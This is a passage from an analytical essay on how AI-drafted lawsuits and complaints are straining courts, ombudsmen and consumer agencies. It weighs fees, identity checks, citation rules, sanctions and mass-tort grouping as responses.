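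The 158% figure applies only to self-represented cases, which are a minority. Shah and Levy's other figures give a rough estimate for the whole civil docket. Total filings rose from about 216,000 to 248,000 a year. If the spring 2025 rates held for every case, entries in the first 180 days rose 43%, from 3.9 million to 5.6 million. About a third of the extra entries came from self-represented cases. The rest came from cases with lawyers, which are far more numerous and whose dockets have also grown longer.

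This supports Georgetown's complaint that the paper treats people without lawyers as the burden. Lawyers use AI too. But the work behind each entry varies. A clerk can process a notice of a new address in moments, while a motion to dismiss can take a judge days. Federal judges also have to read self-represented filings generously, looking for a valid claim even if it is badly framed, so the same entry may take longer. Even hopeless cases take up staff time. TechRound describes one that a court dismissed for lack of a valid claim after clerks had read, recorded and published every page.

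Judges disagree about whether AI makes these cases harder. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and many others find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on, according to *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). She sees errors, but The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling* says she can often follow an argument better when AI helped draft it than when the litigant wrote alone.

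Some judges told Bloomberg that invented citations distract them from the merits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a worldwide tally of court sanctions over AI errors had passed 1,200 by April 2026. Germany's highest social court, which hears disputes over pensions and benefits, warns that AI-generated objections and appeals could permanently overload courts and agencies, according to *When AI floods government services* by the Dutch research institute TNO.

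Both reactions fit Cohen-Sasson's data. Complaints that the study flagged as AI-like had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others, and someone has to check those citations. Judges also dismissed more of the AI-like complaints, 61.1% against 53.6%, and 48% of them ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39% of the others. This may hurt the plaintiffs but save the court work. When the allegations are clear, a judge can see sooner that the law offers no remedy, so a clear but hopeless complaint may take less time than a confused one. This is a guess, because court records don't show how long a judge spent on a file.

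The higher dismissal rate can be consistent with Shah and Levy's finding that outcomes stayed about the same as before. If around one complaint in seven is AI-like and judges dismiss those 7.5 percentage points more often, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about one point.

### Ombudsmen, councils and consumer complaints

Complaint bodies are easier to approach than courts, and some have seen their caseloads grow faster. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article citing TechCrunch, reports that Britain's Housing Ombudsman, which handles tenants' complaints about their landlords, received 2,600 complaints in 2022 and just over 7,000 in 2025. But tenants also had reasons to complain that had nothing to do with chatbots. In November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, an inquest found that mold in a Rochdale flat had killed a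 two-year-old, Awaab Ishak. The case was national news and led to a new housing law in 2023.

At other bodies, complaints have grown more in length than in number. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom-of-information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above the previous peak. An association of local-government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as they used to be, and the longest known one ran to about 200 pages. These figures come from 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. In Wales, Newport City Council describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is still growing, according to Thomas's *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (2026).

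Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) provide the widest survey of such reports in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They searched for surges in demand in 12 countries, using AI tools for much of the search and having a person check each case. From 2,288 candidate services they kept 84, in 11 jurisdictions. Each had evidence of a change in demand, a plausible way for AI to have caused it, and an official or other credible source who attributed the change to AI. In 58 of the 84, that source was an official. Some German social courts, for example, largely attribute a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

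Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50. That may partly reflect how people notice AI, since a 200-page letter about a parking fine stands out, while a short web form looks the same whether a person or AI filled it in. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that the survey can't show how common the problem is or prove that AI is the cause. Some of the increases in their data began before ChatGPT. They also judge the strain so far to be moderate, with the more serious cases mostly in courts and tax appeals, where a successful claim is worth money and the difficulty of writing one used to deter people.

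In the US, the largest numbers come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. It received about 280,000 in 2019. In a later article on Republican efforts to cut the bureau's budget, ProPublica reported more than 2.7 million complaints a year, over 2.3 million of them about credit reporting. Credit reporting complaints have since risen again, to 182% above the monthly average for the previous two years, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

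The bureau blames credit repair companies, which charge people to challenge entries in their credit records, and AI tools that let "bad actors" send "duplicative and spurious" complaints. The two causes are hard to separate because credit repair companies were sending form letters long before chatbots. ProPublica found that more than half of the credit reporting complaints had led to some relief for the consumer, which does not suggest that most were spurious. But a credit reporting company may find it cheaper to delete a disputed entry than to investigate it, so relief does not prove that a complaint was valid.

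The CFPB can take in millions of complaints because it doesn't decide them. It passes each one to the company, 97% of them within a day, and the company answers. Most of the work falls on the companies, and the bureau has to make them take the complaints seriously. Getting them to do so is becoming harder. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* reports plans to dismiss up to 90% of the bureau's employees. Officials told the publication that companies had little incentive to take part once the threat of enforcement was gone.

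### Queues near capacity

Whether a rise in claims causes delay depends mostly on how busy the institution already was. The simplest model of a queue assumes one decision-maker, claims that arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, and a rule of first come, first served. The average time from arrival to decision is then:

wait = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose a tribunal can close 100 claims a month.

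| Claims arriving each month | Average time to a decision | Claims open at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1/20 of a month, about 1.5 days | 4 |
| 95 | 1/5 of a month, about 6 days | 19 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by 10 a month: 120 after a year |

Real cases take far longer because the parties need months to exchange evidence and argue, but the wait grows in the same pattern as claims increase. A 19% increase, from 80 claims to 95, makes the wait four times as long. At 110 claims, the backlog never stops growing, so the formula gives a negative number. A claim filed after five years would wait six months.

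Longer files can overload a tribunal just as extra claims can. If each claim takes 38% more work, a tribunal that could close 100 a month closes only 72, so it falls behind even at 80 new claims a month. Longer files may be the bigger problem for councils and ombudsmen, where length seems to be growing faster than the number of complaints.

Ombudsmen and councils can hire if they get the money, but the federal courts can't easily add judges. Only Congress can create a judgeship, and each new judge must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The last large expansion was in 1990. Federal courts also can't refuse cases because they are busy. Shah and Levy add that judicial guidance keeps judges from drafting opinions with AI, and conclude that the courts' throughput is fixed.

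Their own figures don't quite support that. The federal courts used to close about 2,000 self-represented cases a quarter within 180 days of filing. By spring 2025 they were closing more than 4,000. The number of judges had not doubled, so something else explains the increase. The courts may have had slack, or clerks, staff attorneys and magistrate judges may have absorbed the work. AI-assisted filings may be easier to decide, as Braswell says. Or judges may be spending less time on each case, and the outcomes look the same because most such cases were always going to be dismissed. The last possibility is the worrying one, because these statistics don't distinguish a valid claim dismissed in haste from an invalid one.

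Backlogs could also be growing unnoticed in slower parts of the system. A measure based on the first 180 days mostly captures cases that end early. If a judge postpones a trial to handle the extra dismissals promptly, another litigant waits longer, and the measure doesn't include that litigant's case.

Adding capacity might help less than the formula implies. George Priest, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Private Litigants and the Court Congestion Problem* (1989) that delay discourages people from taking disputes to court. Someone who must wait years for a judgment has a reason to accept a lower settlement now, or not to sue at all. If a reform makes the court faster, people have less reason to settle, more of them take their cases to court, and the queue grows again.

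In the example, a tribunal with 95 arrivals a month could raise its capacity from 100 to 110. If arrivals stayed the same, the wait would fall from six days to two. But if the faster service drew in ten more claims a month, arrivals would rise to 105, the gap between capacity and arrivals would again be five, and the wait would return to six days. The tribunal would still be deciding more disputes, which has some value if the new claims are good ones.

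The strength of this effect must vary a great deal, and a full rebound is the extreme case. Still, easier drafting makes Priest's argument more important. As the effort of writing a complaint disappears, delay becomes a larger part of what discourages people from filing, so a court's waiting time could settle at a higher level than before even with the same number of judges working just as hard.

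Delay also discourages the wrong people. It deters someone who needs a fake nude taken down within days, but not a homeowner who sues to hold off a foreclosure and benefits from a slow court. Foreclosure is among the categories in which self-represented filings have risen.

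## Screening claims before they are heard

Delay is a crude way to keep claims out, so institutions also use more deliberate controls. These usually apply in the same order: a fee, checks on the filer's identity, a form, perhaps a rule about AI, a first reading by a judge, and penalties for false papers. A few people are also ordered to stop filing.

### When a claim is worth filing

Someone who cares only about money will file a claim when

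*p* × *A* > *c*

where *p* is the chance of winning, *A* is the award and *c* is the cost of filing, which includes the fee and the drafting.

In this invented example, two filers each seek $2,000 per claim. The first is a customer with a broken fridge that the shop won't replace. She has a 40% chance of winning, so her claim is worth $800 on average. The second is a company that files thousands of claims and wins 2% of them, mostly by default, so each is worth $40 on average. Before AI, a lawyer would have charged the customer $1,000 to write her claim, and the company would have spent $100 on staff per claim. AI cuts those costs to $10 and $1.

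| Average gain per claim | Customer (wins 40%) | Bulk filer (wins 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, no fee | −$200 | −$60 |
| With AI, no fee | $790 | $39 |
| With AI, $50 fee | $740 | −$11 |
| With AI, $405 fee | $385 | −$366 |
| With AI, $800 fee | −$10 | −$761 |

Without a filing fee, AI leads both the customer and the company to file claims. The customer gets a remedy she couldn't afford before, and the company makes $390,000 by filing 10,000 claims and winning 200. A fee above $39 per claim would make filing unprofitable for the company, but the customer would still file if the fee were below $790.

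That range depends on the size of the award. If the company's claims were worth $50,000 each, it would expect to gain $999 per claim after drafting costs, and the $405 fee to start a civil case in US federal court wouldn't stop it. If the customer wanted a $60 refund, she would expect to gain $14, and a $50 fee would stop her. A fee that stops the company would also stop a person with one honest claim for $2,000 that is just as unlikely to win.

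### Fees and waivers

The rule also works only if the claimant has the money. US federal courts waive the fee for people who can't pay it, but not for companies. The fee therefore still deters corporate bulk filers, but it doesn't deter an individual who qualifies for the waiver and files repeatedly.

Congress tried charging prisoners in 1996, when it made them pay the full federal filing fee in instalments and tightened other rules on their suits. The law professor Margo Schlanger found that prisoners' federal filings fell 43% between 1995 and 2001, while the number of people behind bars rose 23%. Prisoners did not win a larger share of the remaining cases, as they should have if the law had removed mainly hopeless ones. That is partly because the same law made their cases harder to win, so the fee's own effect is unclear. Even so, the result suggests that a fall in claims doesn't necessarily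 mean the remaining ones are stronger.

A fee can separate good claims from bad ones more sharply if the winner gets it back. With a refundable $50 fee, the customer in the example would lose $30 on average and the company $49. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides complaints about banks, lenders and insurers, has tried something similar. Customers still complain for free, but since April 2025, law firms and claims companies acting for them have had to pay £250 for each case after the firm's first ten in a year. The charge drops to £75 if the ombudsman upholds the complaint, according to MPA's *Complaints to ombudsman fall sharply*.

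Those firms brought 29,300 cases in the last three months of 2024 and 2,100 in the same months a year later, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers making “fewer but better” complaints to FOS*. Total complaints fell from 68,400 to 47,300, so direct complaints from customers must have risen from 39,100 to 45,200. For every 100 cases the firms stopped bringing, at most 22 seem to have been brought directly by customers instead. Some of the other 78 were probably weak, since the Financial Ombudsman Service says firms used to withdraw or abandon a high proportion of their cases. Others may have been good claims by people who never complained on their own.

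The fee was not the only cause of the fall in complaints. FStech's *Complaints to Financial Ombudsman fall to lowest level in two years* points to the financial regulator's pause on the handling of complaints about car-loan commissions and its announcement of a separate compensation scheme for them.

The fee can also make good claims unprofitable for firms. Suppose a firm keeps 30% of a £1,400 award, which is £420. To break even, it needs a chance of winning, *p*, of at least 42%, because its expected income of 420*p* must cover the expected net fee of 250 − 175*p*. Excluding complaints about car-loan commissions, the Financial Ombudsman Service upheld 30% of complaints in the spring of 2026. A firm would therefore expect to lose money on a complaint of this size with an average chance of success. This is tolerable only because customers can bring complaints themselves for free.

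The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Charging professional representatives one year on* reports that the service collected £694,700 from the charge in 2025–26, equivalent to about 2,800 full fees. The charge therefore works more by deterring cases than by funding them. Since April 2026 most firms have paid only when a case closes, which helps small firms with little cash, while the largest pay quarterly in advance.

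AI did not cause the surge in complaints that led to this fee, and the fee would not apply to much of an AI-driven surge. A customer who writes a complaint with a chatbot pays nothing. A claims company could also stop representing customers and instead sell them software that writes and submits complaints in their own names. The ombudsman would then receive complaints from thousands of separate people, none of whom would pay the fee.

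### Identity, duplicates and forms

Any limit on claims per person depends on knowing who is filing. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its internet rules in 2017, it did not check names. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of them, using software that made up the names. This happened years before today's AI chatbots, and it would have done more harm at a tribunal, which has to rule on each claim.

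Requiring a verified account would stop such a filer. Verification takes most honest people a few minutes, but it is harder for someone without current identity documents, and a woman reporting a fake nude of herself may not want to send her passport to the site that hosts it. British Columbia's tribunal handles this by taking the applicant's name and banning its publication. Identity checks do little against a claims company with real customers.

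Duplicate claims used to be easier to detect because bulk filers sent the same letter many times, but AI can reword every copy. An institution can instead compare facts such as the respondent, the account number and the date, though this will also match claims from honest people who had the same experience. For example, if a chatbot tells 500 people the same falsehood about a business's staff, the staff's claims will look alike. The institution should group such claims rather than reject them.

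Forms can make claims quicker to read. A 1,500-word limit places no burden on a bulk filer and very little on an honest claimant, and it directly addresses the growth in length that councils and ombudsmen report. Canadian judges describe a similar problem. Mach (2026), in *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts*, reports that filings look cleaner than before but are longer and need more checking.

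Requiring evidence with a claim deters bulk filers if AI can't produce that evidence. AI can now generate photographs, but a letter from the respondent still works because the respondent can confirm that it sent the letter. UK financial complaints work roughly this way, since customers must first complain to the firm and normally give it eight weeks to reply. That wait is reasonable for a disputed bank charge but would be useless for a deepfake. A person defamed by a chatbot may also have only a screenshot as evidence, while the company holds the logs.

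### Rules about using AI

Some courts ban the use of generative AI in filings, some require people to disclose it, and others only remind them that they are responsible for what they sign. Denning gives examples of each approach in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts*. One Texas court requires every filer, including those without lawyers, to certify that a Texas-licensed attorney has checked anything AI contributed, so a person who used ChatGPT because she couldn't afford a lawyer would still need one. The Illinois Supreme Court, by contrast, says that courts should not require disclosure of AI use in pleadings.

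Disclosure alone does little to screen claims. A bulk filer can disclose AI use on every claim or lie about it, and AI detectors are too unreliable to prove the lie. An honest claimant who discloses AI use risks a more sceptical reader. The legal journalist Joe Patrice told NPR that labelling rules would soon be "swamped as useless", since AI is becoming part of nearly all the software lawyers use. Disclosure makes more sense for evidence. Denning describes an order in Cabarrus County, North Carolina, that lets people draft with AI without saying so but requires them to disclose AI-made or AI-altered evidence, generally 90 days before trial. That gives the other side time to hire an expert.

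Florida has dropped its earlier approach of requiring disclosure of AI use. Several of its court circuits, including Miami's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, had issued their own orders. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* orders (2026) replaced them with one statewide rule, under which anyone who signs a filing certifies that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". Judges can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal, but only after hearing from the signer. New York's new Part 161 also makes lawyers and parties responsible for accuracy, according to The Daily Record.

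This rule is better because it targets the harm instead of the tool. Complying takes an honest claimant some hours, though free tools help. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes several from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit. Checking that a case exists is easy, but judging whether it supports the argument is much harder without legal training. A bulk filer can automate the first check, so the rule should improve filings without reducing their number.

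### A first reading by a judge

US federal courts review a case early if the plaintiff has a fee waiver. The judge must dismiss the case if it is frivolous or if the law offers no remedy for the plaintiff's complaint, and often does so before the defendant has received the papers. If the plaintiff pays the fee, the court usually doesn't do this review, and the defendant has to ask for dismissal. A company that paid the $405 fee for each of its claims would therefore face less early scrutiny than a person who filed one claim with a fee waiver.

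A judge who screens a claim early may misunderstand an honest claimant's badly told story and end the case with nobody there to correct the mistake, although judges often allow a second attempt. When a bulk filer's claim is dismissed, the filer loses only one of thousands. Early review saves the defendant the most because it moves work from the defendant's lawyers to the court, so it can't solve a shortage of judges' time.

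### Penalties for invented citations

In the filing rule, a fine adds an expected cost equal to the chance of being fined multiplied by the amount of the fine. The bulk filer in the example makes $39 a claim, so a $500 fine would stop it only if judges imposed one on at least about one claim in 13.

Recent fines for self-represented people have been about that size. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma wrestling coach, Oscar Brownfield, who cited fake cases in a suit against his former employer. The employer wanted $7,000 for the time it had spent, but the judge fined him $500. In August the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered a man to pay his ex-wife C$1,000. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026), he filed his argument after a lawyer told him that the cases in it did not exist.

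Lawyers have had to pay more. An Ontario lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the profession's regulator. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) quotes an expert who says this is the highest such figure in Canada. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of false citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). NPR reported the largest sum, $109,700 in sanctions and costs against a lawyer in Oregon.

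These penalties don't always deter even the people who receive them. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised a court he would not cite a made-up case again. A justice noted that the lawyer then cited more made-up cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

The best count of the problem is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but ignored. The total had reached 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve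 self-represented people, but the judges in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida appeal, noted in August that 497 of the American cases involved lawyers. A separate list by the barrister Matthew Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases by October.

The numbers are now falling. Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven and a half weeks of the fourth. Some of that drop will probably disappear. The database now holds 944 cases from before 2026, which brings the total up to the end of March to about 1,400. In early April, Charlotin's tally was only a little over 1,200. He seems to have found about 200 of those cases later, and the autumn figures should grow in the same way.

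Even so, the count probably did fall by a fifth between the first and third quarters, even though AI drafting was spreading. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models, and the timing supports him, because the count kept rising throughout 2025 despite well-publicized fines against lawyers. Fines may still have taught law firms to check their work, and comparing the trends for lawyers and self-represented people would help show whether they did.

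The errors are also changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a February ruling in which the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit said that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A clerk can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Courts could therefore have more work even if the database has fewer entries.

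### Limits on repeat filers

In autumn 2026 two appeal courts warned that AI-generated filings could take up too much of judges' time. Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal wrote in September that busy courts could "drown in a flood of filings", in criticizing a family lawyer for what it called "AI slop". She denied using AI to write court papers (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*). When the judges gave her a chance to explain herself, she sent them 82 pages, and they referred her to the state bar (Colliander, 2026, *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp*).

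In October Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal wrote that judges "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for irrelevant AI-generated arguments. Mach (2026), in *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*, says that her ruling identified no particular AI error. She objected to length, aggression and legal language with no legal basis, and only suspected that AI had written some of it. Judges may be blaming AI for some bad writing that people did themselves.

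In November the Florida court went further and told its clerk to reject any new filing from a disbarred lawyer unless a lawyer in good standing had signed it. He had filed more than 70 documents in his case since April 2025, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). In May the same court had barred another self-represented litigant from future filings, partly because of invented citations. Other places set a threshold in advance. California can put people on a list of vexatious litigants if they lose five cases in seven years while representing themselves, and they may then need a judge's permission to sue again.

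These limits don't affect first-time claimants, which makes them the fairest control for protecting honest people. But they are harsh on the people they do restrict. Someone who has filed 70 bad documents may still file a good one next, and if he can't pay a lawyer, no judge will see it. Requiring him to ask a judge for permission to file is less harsh, because a good filing can still be accepted.

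They also apply to a named person, so they miss a company that files one claim for each of 10,000 customers. To catch that company, an institution has to count claims per preparer, as the UK ombudsman does.

### The case against strict screening

Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a University of Chicago study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Strict screening could still hurt the 4% who did not lose, and some of the 96% probably had valid claims but presented them badly.

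Suppose 40 of 1,000 claims are valid, and a screen rejects 90% of the invalid claims and 10% of the valid ones. That leaves 96 invalid claims and 36 valid ones, so the share of valid claims rises from 4% to 27% and the number of claims the court must hear falls by 87%. But the 868 rejected claims include four valid ones, and an auditor who checked 100 of the rejected claims at random would more likely than not find none of the four.

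Real screens would probably do worse, because the easiest signs to screen for have little to do with merit. AI detectors have wrongly flagged writing by people working in a second language as AI-generated. Fake citations are a better sign, but the woman in British Columbia who won the maximum penalty against X included one in her reply.

American law also tends to be lenient toward people who represent themselves. In *Haines v. Kerner* (1972), the Supreme Court revived a suit by an Illinois prisoner who said that solitary confinement had injured him. It held that courts must judge a self-represented person's complaint by "less stringent standards" than a lawyer's. Brownfield relied on this leniency when he unsuccessfully asked a judge to cancel his $500 fine.

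AI weakens one reason for leniency toward people without lawyers, since a chatbot can help an untrained person put a claim in legal form. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, told a conference that she had seen better pleadings from people without lawyers. But she also described a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that the cases it cited did not exist. The person who filed it may have been no better able to spot the problem than someone without a chatbot, and that inability is the stronger reason for reading such filings generously.

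Judges answer that leniency burdens other people. Griffin argues that judges' time is limited, so an hour spent explaining why a generated argument is baseless is taken from someone else's case. The Florida panel added that the opponent bears the expense of answering every page. Judges can also read a clumsy complaint generously without accepting invented law, and the man in Quebec knew that the cases he cited were fake. These arguments support penalties for dishonesty and limits on repeat filers more strongly than they support high fees or lawyer-certification rules, which also exclude people who haven't wasted anyone's time.

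In CBA National's *Courts have an AI problem. The solution is more and better AI* (2026), Jason Ward argues that people without lawyers use unreliable AI because courts have offered them nothing better. He wants courts to provide a limited tool instead of punishing people. If such a tool also showed people when a claim had little chance of succeeding, it would change their estimate of *p* instead of raising *c*, and some honest people with hopeless claims would decide not to file. It would not deter a company that already knows it wins 2% of the time.

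## Grouping similar claims: evidence from mass torts

Screening can reduce the number of claims a court hears, but it doesn't help much when 50,000 people have plausible claims against the same company. If the claims are alike, the court can decide the shared issues once and do less in each case. US federal courts have done this for decades in mass torts, where many people blame the same product or conduct for their injuries. Hardly any of those disputes involve AI, so their value as evidence depends on whether AI disputes share the features that make grouping work.

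### From transfer to payment

Since 1968 a panel of seven judges, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, has been able to send similar cases from around the country to one federal judge, who handles everything up to trial. In the resulting *multidistrict litigation* (MDL), each plaintiff keeps her own case, whereas in a class action a few people sue for a defined group and the outcome binds every member who doesn't opt out. Judges rarely allow class actions over physical injuries, because exposure, illness and losses vary too much from person to person.

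The judge appoints lead counsel, a small group of plaintiffs' lawyers who question the defendant's witnesses, read its documents, hire experts and argue motions on behalf of all the plaintiffs. The other plaintiffs' lawyers pay for this work with a share of their fees. Each plaintiff fills in a *fact sheet*, a standard form that asks which product she used, for how long and what a doctor diagnosed. A plaintiff who never returns it can lose her case.

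A few representative cases then go to trial, in what are called *bellwether trials*. Each verdict binds only the people in that trial, but both sides use it to estimate what similar cases are worth. The remaining cases are then supposed to return to their home courts, but only a few percent do. The rest are settled or dismissed.

A mass settlement usually pays by category, according to a grid. For example, a grid might divide the $100 million left after fees among 10,000 people by giving each person points for the severity of their injury.

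| Category | Claimants | Points each | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 1,000 | 50 | $50,000 |
| Moderate | 4,000 | 10 | $10,000 |
| Mild | 5,000 | 2 | $2,000 |

There are 100,000 points in all, so each point is worth $1,000. A claims administrator, usually a specialist company, checks the medical records and assigns the category. A claimant who disagrees can often go to a special master, whom the judge appoints for a limited task.

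If 2,000 people with no real injury got into the moderate category, there would be 120,000 points, each worth $833. A severely injured person would get $41,667 instead of $50,000, and the defendant would still pay $100 million. False claims can raise the settlement amount during negotiations, but after that they reduce what the other claimants receive.

### Why MDLs fill the federal docket

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) lists 202,129 pending cases in 159 MDLs as of June 1, 2026. Of these cases, 94% were in 21 MDLs. The largest MDL, with 68,029 cases, concerns claims that Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder caused cancer.

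Estimates of the share of federal civil cases in multidistrict litigation (MDL) depend on which cases are counted. Thompson Hine's *Federal Rule 16.1*, a guide from a law firm that defends companies, gives about half of all pending cases. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *What you need to know about mass tort multidistrict litigation* (2026) gives nearly two thirds for 2024, but the Chamber, a business lobby, counts only private civil cases. K&L Gates (2026), another defense firm, reported over 340,000 cases in active MDLs, but its footnote shows that this is the number of "total actions", which includes closed ones.

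These are all shares of open cases. The MDL share of new filings is usually much smaller, because MDL cases stay open for so long. Suppose 100 cases arrive each year. Twenty join an MDL and stay open for five years, while the other 80 close after 15 months. At any time, the courts will have 20 × 5 = 100 open MDL cases and 80 × 1.25 = 100 others, so a fifth of the filings makes up half of the open cases.

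The share therefore exaggerates the work, because most of the 68,029 talc cases have sat untouched while the lawyers fought over common questions. In the two months to August 3, the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation counted 889 more talc cases and the number pending rose by 885, so the court closed about four.

### The 3M earplugs

The biggest MDL so far concerned earplugs that 3M and Aearo, a company it had bought, sold to the US military. A whistleblower alleged that the plugs were too short and could loosen in the ear without the wearer noticing. 3M settled the whistleblower's case in 2018, paying the government $9.1 million without admitting liability. Veterans with hearing loss or tinnitus (a persistent ringing in the ears) began to sue, and in April 2019 the panel sent their cases to Judge Casey Rodgers in Florida.

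Law firms advertised heavily for clients, and Rodgers set up an administrative docket where veterans could register claims without first paying the filing fee. At one point the MDL had around 300,000 pending cases, according to Lawsuit Information Center, a site for people considering a suit.

Between spring 2021 and May 2022, juries in 16 trials decided the claims of 19 service members. Thirteen won close to $300 million in total, with individual awards ranging from $1.7 million to $77.5 million. Trying every claim at that pace would have taken more than 15,000 years.

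3M's subsidiary Aearo filed for bankruptcy in July 2022, which could have moved the claims to a bankruptcy court, but a judge dismissed the case the next June. 3M agreed in August 2023 to pay $6 billion in instalments until 2029, provided that at least 98% of claimants accepted, and more than 99% did. Claimants could take a quick fixed payment based on their injury category or wait for an individual evaluation. By June 2026, two of the 391,224 cases ever filed were still pending, according to the panel's report.

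The MDL easily handled the volume of claims, although it took more than four years to reach a settlement. Accuracy is harder to judge. About 250,000 people shared the settlement, an average of around $24,000 each before lawyers' fees. The average trial result, counting the people who lost, was over $15 million, more than 600 times as much. Some of that gap is reasonable, because the verdicts included punitive damages, 3M was appealing, and the company could not have paid $15 million to everyone. But the gap means that the trials did little to establish what a typical claim was worth. 3M settled because it could see from the trials that it would lose often.

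### What claimants and defendants lose

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains mainly about unsupported claims. It argues that plaintiffs' lawyers sign up as many clients as they can without vetting them, and that defendants then settle because of the number of claims, whatever their merits. According to the Chamber, the committee that drafts the federal civil rules has estimated that 20% to 30% of mass tort claims, and perhaps half, may be "marginal and/or frivolous".

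The committee's own account was milder. It relayed reports from judges and lawyers on both sides about claims that turned out to be *unsupportable*, including claims filed after the legal deadline, which may still involve real injuries.

About 141,000 of the earplug cases ever filed, or 36%, did not end up in the settlement. That fits the Chamber's range, but it is only a rough check, because the 36% will include duplicates, people who missed a deadline and people who gave up, as well as people who had never worn the earplugs. Plaintiffs' lawyers also point out that claimants often don't have the proof themselves. The military kept the hearing tests, and few people keep receipts for baby powder they bought in the 1980s.

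The talc litigation shows how little control each plaintiff has when claims are grouped. It began in 2016, and ten years later it had not reached its first federal bellwether trial. The six bellwether plaintiffs then withdrew their two experts on what had caused their cancers, after hearings on whether the testimony was admissible. Nayer reports in *Massive J&J Talc Powder Case Moves Towards Finale* that Johnson & Johnson asked the court to dismiss every case. In July 2026 a magistrate judge ordered all the plaintiffs to explain why she shouldn't do so. Their lawyers replied that dismissal would violate the rights of plaintiffs outside the six.

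There were about 69,000 of those people, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Casts Doubt on 69,000 Cases Alleging J&J Talc Caused Cancer* (2026). Nearly all of them had taken no part in the decision about the experts.

Five days after the order, Johnson & Johnson announced a $5.5 billion commitment to resolve the claims, according to Claims Journal's *J&J to Pay $5.5 Billion to Settle Talc-Related Cancer Claims* (2026). The Chamber could cite this as proof that filing many claims wins money even when the evidence is collapsing. But the company also had reason to fear juries, because in 2018 a Missouri jury awarded 22 women $4.7 billion over talc, and Johnson & Johnson paid more than $2 billion after an appeal. If all of the $5.5 billion went to the federal plaintiffs, each would receive about $80,000 before fees.

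The wait also matters because about half of women with ovarian cancer die within five years of diagnosis, so many of these payments will go to relatives. Talc is an extreme case, but Insurance Business' *MDL wave poised to reshape 2026 casualty landscape* reports that active MDLs in one insurance database began in 2019 on average.

Elizabeth Burch, a law professor at the University of Georgia, and Margaret Williams surveyed 217 people with claims in multidistrict litigation (MDL), many of them women who had sued over pelvic mesh implants. Many respondents did not know what was happening in their cases and felt that nobody had listened to them. Unhappy people are more likely to answer such a survey, but the complaints are believable, since a lawyer with 2,000 clients can't talk to each of them often.

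Grouping also concentrates mistakes, because when one judge rules on the science for everyone, an error affects every case. Judges have disagreed about whether to admit expert testimony linking the heartburn drug Zantac to cancer. In 2022 the federal MDL judge excluded the plaintiffs' experts. In 2024 a Delaware judge let similar experts testify, and the drugmaker GSK agreed to pay up to $2.2 billion to settle about 80,000 state cases. Delaware's Supreme Court later overturned that judge's ruling. Thousands of separate trials would also have produced many errors, but some would have favored plaintiffs and others defendants.

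### Rule 16.1

For decades, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure had no rule specifically for multidistrict litigation (MDL). Under Rule 16.1, which took effect on December 1, 2025, the judge should hold an early management conference, have the lawyers report beforehand on a list of topics, and then issue an order with a plan. One topic is how and when the two sides will exchange information about the factual basis of their claims and defenses.

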